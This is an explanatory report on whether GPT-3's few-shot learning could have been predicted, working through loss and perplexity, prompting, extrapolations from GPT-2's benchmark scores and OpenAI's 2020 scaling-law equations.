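# GPT-3's Few-Shot Learning: Was It Predicted or a Surprise?

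## Language models, loss, prompting, and what counts as a surprise

GPT-3 is a language model, a computer program that predicts how a piece of text continues. OpenAI presented it in May 2020 in *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown, Mann and colleagues, 2020). It was about a hundred times the size of its predecessor, GPT-2, and it could attempt many language tasks after a user typed in a few worked examples, with no further training. Its average prediction error was close to a curve that researchers had fitted to smaller models and published in January 2020. Its abilities still surprised many people. *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (Bommasani and colleagues, 2021) described its way of picking up tasks from typed text as a property "neither specifically trained for nor anticipated to arise". Whether the on-trend error and the unanticipated ability conflict depends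 on how prediction error relates to ability, and on what someone must have said in advance for a result to count as "predicted".

### Predicting the next token

A language model works on tokens, units of text that are usually a word or part of one. Given the tokens so far, it assigns every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. To produce text, software picks a token according to those probabilities, adds it to the end and runs the model again.

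The probabilities depend on the model's parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. During training, a program feeds the model a passage, checks how much probability it gave to the token that came next, and changes the parameters slightly so that this token would have received more. GPT-3 was trained on 300 billion tokens. Nobody has to label the text, because each next token serves as the right answer for the tokens before it.

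A model's size usually means its number of parameters, which is 1.5 billion for GPT-2 and 175 billion for GPT-3. Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations that training takes, and it grows with both the number of parameters and the number of tokens processed. Researchers count it in floating-point operations (FLOP) or in petaflop/s-days. One petaflop/s-day is 10^15 operations a second for a day, or 8.64 × 10^19 operations. Models of very different sizes can take similar amounts of compute to train. Brown and colleagues give the example of RoBERTa-Large, an earlier language model with 355 million parameters, and one of the smaller GPT-3 models, which has nearly 3 billion. Each took roughly 50 petaflop/s-days, because OpenAI trained its models on far fewer tokens than was typical for their size.

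The standard score for a language model is its loss: its average error in predicting the next token of text that it did not see in training. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, explains the calculation with the sentence "I really like chocolate". One gives the model "I really like" and looks up the probability it assigned to "chocolate", then does the same for every other token to be predicted. The loss is the average of the negative natural logarithms of these probabilities, and perplexity is the exponential of the loss:

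loss = −(1/N) × Σ ln p(token | all earlier tokens)

perplexity = e^loss

Suppose that each word is one token and that a model assigns the following probabilities, which are invented for the purpose.

| Token to predict | Probability assigned | −ln(probability) |
|---|---|---|
| really | 0.5 | 0.693 |
| like | 0.25 | 1.386 |
| chocolate | 0.125 | 2.079 |
| Average (the loss) | | 1.386 |

The loss is 1.386 nats (the unit used with natural logarithms), and the perplexity is e^1.386, or 4. Roughly, the model does as well as if it were choosing among four equally likely tokens at each step. Raschka advises treating this reading only as an intuition, because the spread of likely tokens varies widely from one position to the next. A perfect predictor has a loss of 0 and a perplexity of 1. A model that spread its probability evenly over a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens would have a perplexity of 50,000.

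Two models can have the same average loss but give a particular word very different probabilities. If a second model reversed the probabilities in the table, so that "really" got 0.125 and "chocolate" got 0.5, its loss would still be 1.386 nats, but it would be four times as likely to produce "chocolate". If that word were the answer to a test question, the two models would get very different marks. The lecture notes of Stanford CS324, a university course on large language models, give a more striking example, in which a good model is mixed with 5% junk, so that on average one token in twenty is gibberish. The text becomes horrible to read, yet perplexity rises by only about 5%, which is a change in loss of about 0.05 nats. Loss rises sharply when a model gives almost no probability to a token that then occurs, but only slightly when it spreads a little probability over nonsense.

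Comparisons of loss also need to use the same test text, split into tokens in the same way. Hugging Face's *Perplexity of fixed-length models*, a technical guide from a company that hosts AI models, warns that how one splits text into tokens directly affects perplexity. A model can also have a low loss on news articles and a high one on computer code.

### Fine-tuning and prompting

A loss figure is of little use to someone who wants a sentence translated or a question answered. By 2019, developers normally prepared a language model for such tasks in two stages. In pre-training, they trained it to predict tokens (or, in some designs, to fill in missing ones) on a large body of unlabelled text. In fine-tuning, they trained it further on labelled examples of a single task, which changed its parameters. Bommasani and colleagues say the field generally adopted this approach after BERT, a 2018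 Google model. Before then, language-model pre-training had been one of several specialties.

Fine-tuning gave strong results on many benchmarks, the standard tests that researchers use to compare systems, but each task typically required its own set of thousands to hundreds of thousands of labelled examples. Brown and colleagues also objected that a large model trained on a narrow set of examples can learn accidental patterns in them, so that its benchmark score exaggerates how well it does the underlying task. They added that people often need only a short instruction or a couple of demonstrations to do a new task.

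Prompting leaves the parameters alone and puts the task into the text that the model is to continue, called the prompt. A zero-shot prompt contains an instruction and no worked example:

```
Translate English to French.
bread =>
```

A one-shot prompt adds a single example:

```
Translate English to French.
house => maison
bread =>
```

A few-shot prompt adds several:

```
Translate English to French.
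house => maison
Tuesday => mardi
green apple => pomme verte
bread =>
```

In each case the model assigns probabilities to the next token, as it did in training. The prompt works if "pain" is the likely continuation. Fine-tuning on the same pairs would change the model's parameters, and the pairs would no longer be needed afterward. Examples in a prompt leave the parameters unchanged and affect the output only while they are in the text. The amount of text a model can take in at once also limits the number of examples. GPT-3 could take in 2,048 tokens, which left room for 10 to 100 examples of most tasks.

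In-context learning is improvement at a task that comes from the text in the prompt, without any change to the model's parameters. One can measure it by adding examples one at a time and plotting the score. It is harder to say what the improvement consists of. Brown and colleagues point out that a zero-shot instruction can be unclear even to a person: someone asked to make a table of world records for the 200-metre dash may not know what columns to include. An example can therefore help a model that can already do the task by showing which task and format the user wants. It might also teach the model something it could not do before. A model that has seen a lot of French probably needs the three pairs above only to identify the task and format. In a footnote, Brown and colleagues say that their terms leave open whether a model learns new tasks from the prompt or recognises patterns from its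 training.

Scores under prompting also come from token probabilities, but less directly than loss does. On multiple-choice tests, Brown and colleagues compared the probabilities that the model gave to the possible answers. The model gets a question right only when the correct answer has a higher probability than every wrong one. If the model raises the correct answer from 0.10 to 0.30 while a wrong answer stays at 0.40, its loss improves but its score stays the same. A further small gain can then make its answer correct.

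### Measuring a jump in years of past progress

Surprise describes people's reactions, so the size of a jump has to be measured another way. AI Impacts, a research group that studies the history of technology for evidence about the future of AI, proposed a measure in *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI*, first published in 2018. (AGI, artificial general intelligence, is AI with roughly the full range of human abilities.) The group defines a discontinuity as an advance that pushes some measure of progress substantially above what one would expect from extrapolating the past. Its size is the number of years the same improvement would have taken at the earlier rate of progress.

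AI Impacts' *Methodology for discontinuous progress investigation* gives an invented example. A quantity stood at 600 units five years ago and had been growing by 2 units a year. A new development takes it to 800. That gain of 200 units would have taken 100 years at the old rate. It took 5, so the discontinuity is 95 years. AI Impacts calls a discontinuity moderate if it is at least 10 years and large if it is at least 100.

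The 2018 page's example from AI is a 2007 jump in the ratings of the best chess programs, worth a bit over five years of earlier progress. AI Impacts re-examined these ratings in *Historic trends in chess AI* (2020), where it assumed a straight-line trend, dated the jump to 2008 and put it at four years. Both figures are well under the ten-year mark. AI Impacts attributes the jump partly to a strong new program, Deep Rybka 3, and partly to faster test computers, which the Swedish association that compiles the ratings seems to have introduced at the same time.

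Larger jumps do occur. AI Impacts examined 38 technological trends in *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015, last substantially updated in April 2020) and found at least one discontinuity of ten years or more in 20 of them. That proportion is best read as a loose upper limit, because the group picked trends that looked likely to contain jumps. AlexNet, the 2012 image-recognition program that many people regard as the start of the deep-learning boom, fell short of ten years on the measures that AI Impacts checked. An advance can apparently seem like a breakthrough to a whole field and still be a modest step on a chart, although in this case the earlier trend rested on only two years of competition results.

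The method has limits that matter for GPT-3. A researcher has to choose the shape of the past trend, and that choice can decide the answer. The steamship Great Eastern was about 400 years ahead of an exponential trend in ship size, but 11 or 13 years ahead of a hyperbolic one, which bends upwards more sharply. AI Impacts requires at least two earlier data points to calculate a discontinuity, and OpenAI's own series had exactly two before GPT-3. The group also excludes measures that start from zero. The first scooter of a given brand, for example, is an infinite jump in the number of such scooters, but that jump is not very informative. Few-shot learning would be a similar case if it was new with GPT-3, but if weaker versions existed before, there is a trend to compare it with.

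### Four questions about GPT-3

"Was GPT-3 predictable?" runs together at least four questions, and a forecast that answers one of them may have no bearing on the others.

| Question | A statement that would have answered it beforehand |
|---|---|
| Loss | A model trained with this much compute will have a loss of so many nats on this text. |
| Task scores | With 50 examples in its prompt, that model will get this percentage of this test right. |
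| Kind of ability | A large enough language model will do, from examples in its prompt, tasks that otherwise call for fine-tuning. |
| Date | Somebody will train a model of this size by the middle of 2020. |

A loss forecast predicts a model's error from its size, data or compute, but not when anyone will pay for the computers. The trend in loss over time can therefore change abruptly. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) estimates that OpenAI's loss began to fall about seven times faster in 2026 than in the preceding years. A model's loss also doesn't show which abilities it has. When *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) proposed perplexity as a shared measure of progress for AI developers, the AI-risk writer Eliezer Yudkowsky replied that nobody had predicted which capabilities would appear at which level of perplexity.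 *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Zvi Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes his reply but judges the measure highly useful.

The kind of ability is the hardest of the four to define, partly because researchers use the word "emergent" in different ways. The position paper *Key Claims in LLM Research Have a Long Tail of Footnotes* (2023) lists several meanings. An emergent property may be one that nobody explicitly trained for, one that is absent in smaller models and present in larger ones, or one that the developers were unaware of. In-context learning could meet one of these definitions and fail another. The survey *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025) says it can develop gradually. Whether an ability is new is a separate question from whether scores jump, since a new kind of ability may grow smoothly with model size and a score may jump on a task that everyone expected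 models to master eventually.

OpenAI's own accounts do not settle what the company expected. Dario Amodei, who co-wrote the GPT-3 paper, said in a press statement that the team had set out to build a model ten times larger than any before it and that few-shot learning "emerged" from it. "Language Models are Few-Shot Learners" presents GPT-3 as a test of the hypothesis that in-context learning might improve strongly with scale, since it depends on absorbing many skills into the parameters and loss had already improved smoothly with scale. This is a prediction of a kind, but it contains no number and was published with the results, so it is weak evidence of what anyone believed before the training run.

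For this reason, "predicted" should mean more than that the outcome looks natural afterwards. The best evidence is a forecast written down beforehand and specific enough to have turned out wrong. Without one, a rule is enough if it was available at the time and would have produced the answer without any choice informed by the result. The hyperbolic curve for ship sizes would qualify only if people had reason to prefer it before the Great Eastern was afloat. A sound rule can also be narrow. OpenAI later forecast a test score for GPT-4, the successor to GPT-3, from models that used a thousandth of the compute, but the 2023 position paper notes that the developers knew the test in advance and had optimised for predictable scaling. The forecast was a real success on that test, but it is much weaker evidence that scores could be predicted on tests nobody had chosen yet.

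The reactions of 2020 are imperfect evidence of whether GPT-3's results were predicted. People who had never seen the January equations could be astonished by a loss that those equations implied, and others who claimed afterwards to have expected few-shot learning may have expected only that larger models would be better.

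## February 2019: GPT-2's results and what a line through them predicts

OpenAI announced GPT-2 on 14 February 2019, fifteen months before GPT-3. The accompanying paper gave a reason to expect language models to learn tasks that nobody trained them to do, and it listed test scores for models of four sizes. A reader in 2019 could have drawn a line through those scores and extended it to GPT-3's size.

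### Why a text predictor might learn to translate

*Language Models are Unsupervised Multitask Learners* (Radford, Wu and colleagues) argued that training a model on labelled examples of a single task produced narrow experts. The two most ambitious attempts to train one model on many tasks had used 10 and 17 pairs of dataset and training objective. Radford and colleagues suspected a general system might need hundreds or thousands of such pairs, more than anyone could easily build by hand.

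They proposed to get the tasks from ordinary text instead. A model that does one task has to estimate p(output | input), and a model that does many has to estimate p(output | input, task). A piece of text can contain the task, input and output: an instruction to translate into French, then an English sentence, then its French version. Supervised training on this sequence would score the model only on the French tokens, while language modelling scores it on every token. A model that predicted the whole sequence as well as possible would therefore also translate as well as possible.

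That argument is about an ideal model, and a real training run may fall far short of it. In preliminary experiments with text in this tidy form, Radford and colleagues found that large enough models learned several tasks at once, but much more slowly than under supervised training.

Web pages rarely label a task this clearly, but they often demonstrate one. In one page from GPT-2's training data, a speaker who hates the word "perfume" says it is somewhat better in French: "parfum". A model that predicts a translation after "in French" will give "parfum" a higher probability and so have a lower loss. Radford and colleagues speculated that a language model with enough capacity would "begin to learn to infer and perform the tasks demonstrated in natural language sequences", because doing so helps it predict the text.

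The argument required text as varied as possible, so OpenAI collected pages that users of the discussion site Reddit had linked to, using only links with at least three "karma", the site's measure of other users' approval. This dataset, WebText, held about 8 million documents and 40 gigabytes of text. The team removed Wikipedia, because many test datasets draw on it, and tried to remove pages that were not in English. They then trained four models, with 117 million, 345 million, 762 million and 1,542 million parameters, and called the largest GPT-2.

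### GPT-2's scores

GPT-2 set records on seven of eight language-modelling datasets without training on any of them. The exception was the One Billion Word Benchmark, whose compilers had shuffled its sentences and so destroyed any structure longer than a sentence.

Two of the tests matter most for a comparison with GPT-3, because OpenAI published scores on them for all four GPT-2 sizes and later tested GPT-3 on them too. On Penn Treebank, a standard collection of text, GPT-2 had a perplexity of 35.76, against a previous record of 46.54. LAMBADA tests whether a model can predict the last word of a passage when a person would need at least 50 tokens of context to guess it. GPT-2 got 52.66% of these words right. Most of its errors were words that could have continued the sentence but could not have ended it, so Radford and colleagues added a stop-word filter, which bars common words of this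 kind as answers. Accuracy rose to 63.24%. The previous record was 59.23%, and OpenAI's *Better language models and their implications* (2019) put human accuracy above 95%.

On tasks closer to what a user might want, GPT-2 was much weaker:

- **Reading comprehension.** CoQA is a set of conversations in which one person asks questions about a document and another answers. GPT-2 scored 55 F1, a measure from 0 to 100 of how far the words of an answer overlap with those of reference answers. People score 89. GPT-2 matched or beat three of four baseline systems that had trained on more than 127,000 question-answer pairs, but it often relied on shortcuts, such as answering any "who" question with a name from the document.
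- **Summarisation.** The team put "TL;DR:" (too long; didn't read) after a news article and took the next three sentences as the summary. The average score on ROUGE, which measures overlap with a human summary, was 21.40. Three sentences picked at random from the article scored 20.98, and the best specialised system scored 32.75. Without the "TL;DR:" hint the score fell to 15.03, so the hint did change what the model was doing.
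- **Translation.** From English to French GPT-2 scored 5 BLEU, a measure from 0 to 100 of overlap with a human translation. That is slightly worse than replacing each word from an automatically built dictionary. From French to English it scored 11.5, against 33.5 for the best system trained without translated pairs. Even this surprised the team, since only about 10 megabytes of French had slipped past their filter.
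- **Factual questions.** GPT-2 answered 4.1% of Natural Questions, a set of factual questions, with no documents to consult. Systems that could look up documents answered 30 to 50%. In a footnote, Alec Radford reports trying 100 of the questions and getting 17, then admits to 14 plus three "should have gotten".

The paper's abstract states that a larger model "improves performance in a log-linear fashion across tasks". On a log-linear trend, each multiplication of model size by the same factor adds the same amount to the score. The results fit this trend only loosely. On the Children's Book Test, which asks for a missing word from ten choices, accuracy on common nouns rose from 87.65% to 92.35% to 93.45% as model size increased, then fell to 93.30%. Radford and colleagues described their results as much noisier across tasks than earlier results on how loss changes with scale. They also noted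 that on translation and question answering, models beat trivial baselines only once they were large enough.

"Language Models are Unsupervised Multitask Learners" called GPT-2's zero-shot performance "still far from use-able" in practical terms and gave fine-tuning on standard benchmarks as the next step. OpenAI's announcement was bolder, saying that since such tasks are a subset of language modelling, "we can expect performance to increase further with more compute and data". OpenAI therefore predicted improvement well before GPT-3, but it didn't say how much, so a small improvement would have confirmed the prediction as well as a large one.

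### Example pairs in GPT-2's prompts

The paper describes all these tests as zero-shot, but for two of them the prompt contained worked examples. For translation, Radford and colleagues gave GPT-2 several pairs in the form "english sentence = french sentence", then a new English sentence followed by an equals sign. For Natural Questions, they started the prompt with example questions and answers to show the model the short style of answer they wanted. This is few-shot prompting. Brown and colleagues acknowledged that such tests are better described as one-shot or few-shot, because GPT-2 had in effect received training examples.

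The technique is therefore at least as old as GPT-2. But Radford and colleagues did not report how much the examples helped. They gave no translation or question-answering scores without the pairs or with different numbers of them. Their only similar comparison was between prompts with and without "TL;DR:", which is an instruction rather than an example. A reader in 2019 could see that GPT-2 did something with examples in its prompt, but had no figures for judging whether larger models would make better use of them.

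### Extending the line to 175 billion parameters

The following calculation is this report's own illustration, based on the published scores for the two tests described above, LAMBADA and Penn Treebank. OpenAI did not issue it as a forecast in 2019.

| Parameters | LAMBADA accuracy | Points gained per tenfold increase in size, from the model before | Penn Treebank perplexity | Penn Treebank loss (nats per word) |
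|---|---|---|---|---|
| 117 million | 45.99% | | 65.85 | 4.187 |
| 345 million | 55.48% | 20.2 | 47.33 | 3.857 |
| 762 million | 60.12% | 13.5 | 40.31 | 3.697 |
| 1,542 million | 63.24% | 10.2 | 35.76 | 3.577 |

A log-linear trend in LAMBADA accuracy has the form:

accuracy = 63.24 + b × log10(parameters / 1.542 billion)

The line through the smallest and largest models has a slope b of (63.24 − 45.99) / log10(1,542 / 117), or 15.4 points per tenfold increase. GPT-3 has 113 times as many parameters as GPT-2, and log10 of 113 is about 2.055. The forecast for GPT-3 is then:

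63.24 + 15.4 × 2.055 = 94.9%

A least-squares line through all four points gives almost the same answer, 96%. But the third column of the table shows that the gains were already shrinking, so a forecaster might have used only the last two models, whose slope is 10.2 points, and predicted 84%.

GPT-3 scored 76.2% zero-shot, 8 points below the cautious line and nearly 19 below the bold one. With examples in the prompt it scored 86.4%, close to the cautious line, but that match is a coincidence because the line runs through scores that GPT-2 achieved without examples. Only the zero-shot score tests it.

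A straight line was bound to fail eventually, because accuracy cannot pass 100%. The bold line reaches that limit at about 375 billion parameters. Accuracy flattened in other models too. *Scaling Language Models* (2021) reports that DeepMind's Gopher series scored 41.2% on LAMBADA with 117 million parameters and 62.1% with 1.4 billion. A line through those two points predicts 107% for the 280-billion-parameter Gopher, which scored 74.5%. For OpenAI's models, the cautious line was still close at 13 billion parameters. It predicts 72.7%, and the GPT-3 model of that size scored 72.5%. Most of the shortfall appeared between 13 billion and 175 billion parameters.

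A straight line through the Penn Treebank perplexities does not work, because it would fall below zero well before GPT-3's size. A power law in the loss is more sensible. Under a power law, each doubling of model size cuts the loss by the same percentage. OpenAI's equations of January 2020 have this form, so choosing it involves some hindsight. The loss here is averaged per word, not per token.

loss = 3.577 × (parameters / 1.542 billion)^−a

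The smallest and largest models give a = ln(4.187 / 3.577) / ln(1,542 / 117), or 0.061. This predicts a loss of 2.68 nats at 175 billion parameters, or a perplexity of 14.6. Using only the two largest models gives a = 0.047, which predicts a loss of 2.87 nats, or a perplexity of 17.6. GPT-3's actual perplexity was 20.5, or 3.02 nats. It improved on GPT-2 by 0.56 nats, less than the 0.90 and 0.71 nats that the two calculations predicted.

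So on both tests, GPT-3 without examples did worse than a trend through GPT-2's results would suggest. A reader who had trusted that trend in February 2019 could have been surprised by these scores the following year only because they were so low.

A line drawn from the results available a year later would have predicted a lower score for GPT-3. In early 2020, Microsoft's 17-billion-parameter Turing-NLG held the LAMBADA record at 68.0%, while even the cautious GPT-2 line gives 74% for a model of that size. Turing-NLG was also only 1.5 points better than a model half its size. In April 2020, Yonatan Bisk and colleagues cited that small gain in arguing that expanding hardware and data by orders of magnitude was "not the path forward". Extending the slope between those two models gives about 73% at 175 billion parameters. GPT-3 beat that by 3 points zero-shot and by more than 13 with examples,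 and Brown and colleagues presented the result as an answer to Bisk. Whether GPT-3 was above or below trend on LAMBADA therefore depends on whether one uses the GPT-2 line or the 2020 line, both of which could be drawn before its release.

### How much weight the line can bear

The line runs through only four points, which span just a thirteenfold range of model sizes. Reaching GPT-3 means extending it to a model 113 times larger than the largest of the four, almost twice the range of the data on a logarithmic scale.

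The LAMBADA scores also come from different procedures. GPT-2's 63.24% depends on the stop-word filter, which Brown and colleagues mention as an earlier, partial fix for a problem they addressed with examples in the prompt. If GPT-3's zero-shot score involved no filter, the fair starting point is GPT-2's unfiltered 52.66%. Radford and colleagues give an unfiltered score only for the largest model, but if the filter added the same 10.6 points at every size, removing it lowers both forecasts by that amount, which is about as much as switching from one line to the other changes them. The forecasts become 84% and 74%, and GPT-3's 76.2% falls between them.

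An estimated 57% of LAMBADA's test examples appeared in GPT-3's training data, according to a figure that *Multitask Prompted Training Enables Zero-Shot Task Generalization* (2021) attributes to GPT-3's developers. Brown and colleagues judged the effect on GPT-3's score to be negligible, but the 2021 paper suggests that the overlap may explain part of GPT-3's large lead over the paper's own model. GPT-2's overlap was tiny, and removing the affected examples lowered its accuracy from 63.2% to 62.9%. If the overlap inflated GPT-3's score, its true performance was even further below the line.

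Penn Treebank is cleaner in this respect because it predates the modern internet, but its text has oddities such as punctuation split off from words. Radford and colleagues found that undoing these before the test improved GPT-2's perplexity by 2.5 to 5 points on datasets of this kind. GPT-3 missed the two forecasts by similar amounts, 3 and 6 points, so the comparison holds only if OpenAI prepared the text the same way both times.

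Finally, GPT-3 differed from GPT-2 in more than size. Its training data included Wikipedia, two collections of books and much general web text, and 7% of its words were not English. GPT-2 could also have learned more from its own data, since its loss was still falling when training stopped. Extrapolating from model size alone means assuming that everything else improved at the same rate as it had between the small and large GPT-2 models, which were all trained on the same dataset.

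### GPT-2 and GPT-3 side by side

The other results that the two models have in common show larger gains. Brown and colleagues did not repeat the summarisation test.

| Test | GPT-2 | Examples in GPT-2's prompt? | GPT-3 zero-shot | GPT-3 one-shot | GPT-3 few-shot |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LAMBADA, accuracy | 63.24% (52.66% unfiltered) | No | 76.2% | 72.5% | 86.4% |
| Penn Treebank, perplexity (lower is better) | 35.76 | No | 20.5 | | |
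| Winograd schemas, accuracy | 70.70% | No | 88.3% | 89.7% | 88.6% |
| CoQA, F1 | 55 | Only the conversation so far | 81.5 | 84.0 | 85.0 |
| English to French, BLEU | 5 | Yes | 25.2 | 28.3 | 32.6 |
| French to English, BLEU | 11.5 | Yes | 21.2 | 33.7 | 39.2 |
| Natural Questions, accuracy | 4.1% | Yes | 14.6% | 23.0% | 29.9% |

(Winograd schemas are sentences in which a reader needs common sense to tell what a pronoun refers to. The set has only 273 of them.)

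For translation and Natural Questions, GPT-2 should be compared with few-shot GPT-3, since both were given examples. English-to-French rose from 5 to 32.6 BLEU, and Natural Questions from 4.1% to 29.9%. Gains this large can turn a curiosity into something useful, but model size doesn't explain all of the improvement. OpenAI had tried to keep French out of GPT-2's training data and deliberately allowed other languages in GPT-3's. Natural Questions relies heavily on details from Wikipedia, which was excluded from GPT-2's training data but which GPT-3 saw more than three times during training. The GPT-3 series also includes a model with 1.3 billion parameters, slightly smaller than GPT-2, which answered 9.7% of the questions correctly when given examples, more than double GPT-2's score.

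GPT-2's results also gave little basis for a numerical forecast on these tasks. GPT-2 answered 5.3 times as many Natural Questions correctly as the smallest model, which implies that the smallest model scored about 0.8%. A straight line through those two scores, plotted against the logarithm of model size, reaches 10% at GPT-3's size. If the score instead multiplied by 5.3 with every thirteenfold increase in size, it would reach 87%. GPT-3 scored 29.9%, which is between the two, but that range is wide enough to include almost any result, disappointing or amazing. The paper's log-linear claim supports the straight line, and few-shot GPT-3 scored nearly three times what that line predicts.

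A line through one score per model cannot predict how much adding examples will improve that score. Examples often helped GPT-3 a lot. They added 18 BLEU points on French-to-English translation and doubled its score on Natural Questions, but they made almost no difference on Winograd schemas.

A quick experiment in 2019 would not have settled the matter either, because the effect of examples varied by task. On Natural Questions, examples raised the 1.3-billion-parameter model from 4.4% to 9.7%, proportionally as much as they raised GPT-3, so a similar test on GPT-2 might well have shown the effect. On LAMBADA, examples lowered the same model's score from 63.6% to 57.0%. Somebody who had tried the LAMBADA prompt on a model of GPT-2's size could reasonably have concluded that examples hurt performance, even though they raised the next model up, with 2.7 billion parameters, from 67.1% to 78.1%.

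## January 2020: what the scaling laws predicted and what they left open

The lines through GPT-2's scores were based on only four models. In January 2020, OpenAI published equations for loss based on a much wider range of training runs. Anyone who later learned GPT-3's size and how much text it was trained on could use these equations to predict its loss without further fitting.

### Power laws before OpenAI's

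By January 2020, researchers already knew that error falls predictably as models train on more data. Hestness, Narang and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Learning Scaling is Predictable, Empirically*, trained models for translation, language modelling, image classification and speech recognition on larger and larger portions of the same datasets. In all four, error followed a power law in the amount of data. For language models that predict whole words, the exponent was about 0.066, so doubling the data cut the loss by 4.5%. At that rate, halving the loss would take more than 30,000 times as much text.

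Existing theory had suggested much steeper exponents, of 0.5 or 1. Hestness and colleagues also found that changing a network's design shifted the curve up or down but left its slope nearly the same. A slope measured on one design may therefore still hold for the next, which is useful for forecasting.

Rosenfeld, Rosenfeld and colleagues (2019), in *A Constructive Prediction of the Generalization Error Across Scales*, put data and model size into one equation. Leaving out an adjustment for models so small that they only guess, it has the form:

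error = a × (data)^−α + b × (model size)^−β + c

The constant c is the error that would remain however large the model and dataset became. Rosenfeld and colleagues tested the equation by fitting it to small runs, with up to a sixteenth of the parameters and an eighth of the data, and using it to predict full-scale results. The predictions were off by less than 5% on average. Their largest language model had only 41 million parameters, though, and GPT-3 was more than 4,000 times larger.

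### OpenAI's equations

In *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020) studied the Transformer, the neural-network design behind GPT-2 and GPT-3. Their models ranged from 768 parameters to 1.5 billion, and their training sets from 22 million tokens to 23 billion. The text came from WebText2, an enlarged version of GPT-2's training data.

They found that a model's shape hardly mattered. A network with 6 very wide layers came within 3% of the loss of GPT-2's 48-layer design. Model size, data and compute mattered much more, and loss followed a power law in each of them as long as the other two were not holding the model back:

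```
L(N) = (8.8 × 10^13 / N)^0.076
L(D) = (5.4 × 10^13 / D)^0.095
L(C) = (3.1 × 10^8 / C)^0.050
```

L is the loss in nats per token. N is the number of parameters, excluding the embedding tables that turn tokens and their positions into lists of numbers. D is the number of tokens in the training set, and C is training compute in petaflop/s-days. The first equation assumes training to convergence, when the loss has almost stopped falling. The third assumes that developers choose the best model size for their compute and use a small batch, so that the model processes few tokens between parameter updates.

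| What grows | Exponent | Fall in loss from doubling it | Fall in loss from a tenfold increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parameters | 0.076 | 5.1% | 16% |
| Training data | 0.095 | 6.4% | 20% |
| Training compute | 0.050 | 3.4% | 11% |

These are percentages, so the gains in nats shrink as the loss falls. Kaplan and colleagues had no theory to explain the equations and warned that without one it was hard to say when to trust the equations.

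Larger models reached a given loss after seeing fewer tokens, so Kaplan and colleagues recommended training a very large model and stopping well before convergence, at a loss about 10% above the converged value. They wrote that "big models may be more important than big data". Under their equations, a developer with ten times as much compute should make the model about 5 times larger and train it on only about twice as much text.

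Porian, Wortsman and colleagues (2024), in *Resolving Discrepancies in Compute-Optimal Scaling of Language Models*, describe this advice as influential in determining GPT-3's size. But OpenAI did not follow it exactly, choosing a smaller model and more text than the fitted formula gives. For GPT-3's compute, the formula gives roughly 300 to 500 billion parameters, depending on the batch size, which would have left enough compute for only 100 to 170 billion tokens.

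### The predicted loss of GPT-3

The model-size equation gives a first estimate. Between 1.5 billion and 175 billion parameters, it implies that converged loss changes by a factor of:

(175 / 1.5)^−0.076 = 0.70

That is a fall of about 30%, from 2.30 nats to 1.60. But OpenAI did not train GPT-3 to convergence, so 1.60 is too low a forecast. The right equation to use is the compute equation, which requires an estimate of GPT-3's training compute. Training takes about 6 operations per parameter per token: 2 to make the prediction and 4 to work out how to adjust the parameters.

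```
compute = 6 × (175 × 10^9) × (300 × 10^9)
        ≈ 3.15 × 10^23 operations
        ≈ 3,640 petaflop/s-days

L = (3.1 × 10^8 / 3,640)^0.050 ≈ 1.76 nats
```

The two estimates are consistent. Stopping 10% above a converged loss of 1.60 nats also gives 1.76.

Brown and colleagues plotted loss against compute for GPT-3, its seven smaller siblings and six tiny models, the smallest with 100,000 parameters. The power law held for two more orders of magnitude of compute than Kaplan and colleagues had covered, with "only a slight (if any) departure". In October 2020, Henighan, Kaplan and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Autoregressive Generative Modeling*, gave the equation of a curve fitted to these results:

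L(C) = (3.47 × 10^8 / C)^0.048

At GPT-3's compute this curve gives 1.73 nats, 0.03 below the forecast. The new exponent, 0.048, is close to the old one, 0.050. The 0.03 gap is small compared with both the variation between runs and the predicted improvement. Kaplan and colleagues had seen differences of about 0.02 nats between runs that differed only in their random starting values, and the equations implied an improvement of about half a nat from a converged model of GPT-2's size to GPT-3.

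The match in absolute loss is partly luck. The 1.73 comes from a fitted curve, not a direct measurement of GPT-3's loss. The two sets of models also trained on different mixtures of text, and GPT-3 could take in twice as many tokens at once. These differences could have raised or lowered GPT-3's loss by more than 0.03 nats. The similar slope is stronger evidence that the law held, because different text would be more likely to shift the whole curve than to change its slope.

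The January paper also contained a second compute equation, fitted to runs that all used the same batch size. It has an exponent of 0.057 and predicts a loss of 1.61 nats for GPT-3, which would have been a clear miss. But Kaplan and colleagues had specified in a footnote that the version with an exponent of 0.050 was the one to use for predictions, so the choice of equation did not depend on knowing GPT-3's result. OpenAI seems not to have published the resulting forecast of 1.76 nats before it trained the model.

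Brown and colleagues said they trained eight sizes of model partly to test whether the power law held for both loss and language tasks. It could have failed, because training GPT-3 took more than 200 times as much compute as the largest standard runs in the January paper.

The scaling laws' success applies to text similar to the training data. Kaplan and colleagues found that loss on other kinds of text, such as books and Wikipedia, fell in parallel with loss on WebText2, but they did not claim that it would fall by the same percentage on every dataset. On Penn Treebank, which has unusual formatting, GPT-3's loss per word was only 16% below GPT-2's.

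### A breakdown predicted near GPT-3's scale

Kaplan and colleagues expected their equations to fail eventually, because text is partly unpredictable and no model can reach a loss of zero. They also found a contradiction that set a rough limit on how far the equations could hold.

The scaling laws' advice to add data slowly eventually makes two of their equations contradict each other. If developers follow that advice, training data grows only as compute to the power of about 0.27. According to the data equation, loss can fall no faster than data to the power of −0.095, so it can fall only as compute to the power of about −0.03. The compute equation has loss falling faster, with an exponent of −0.050. With enough compute, it predicts a lower loss than the data equation allows for that amount of text, so at least one of the equations must be wrong by then.

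Kaplan and colleagues put the crossing point at around 10^4 petaflop/s-days, with a trillion parameters, a trillion tokens and a loss of 1.7 nats. GPT-3 used a little over a third of that compute. The paper describes its estimates as highly uncertain, by a factor of ten in either direction, because small differences in the formulas move the crossing a long way. For example, the paper gives two rounded versions of its rule for how much data to use, which differ by about a factor of two. One puts the crossing at about 11,000 petaflop/s-days and the other at over 100,000.

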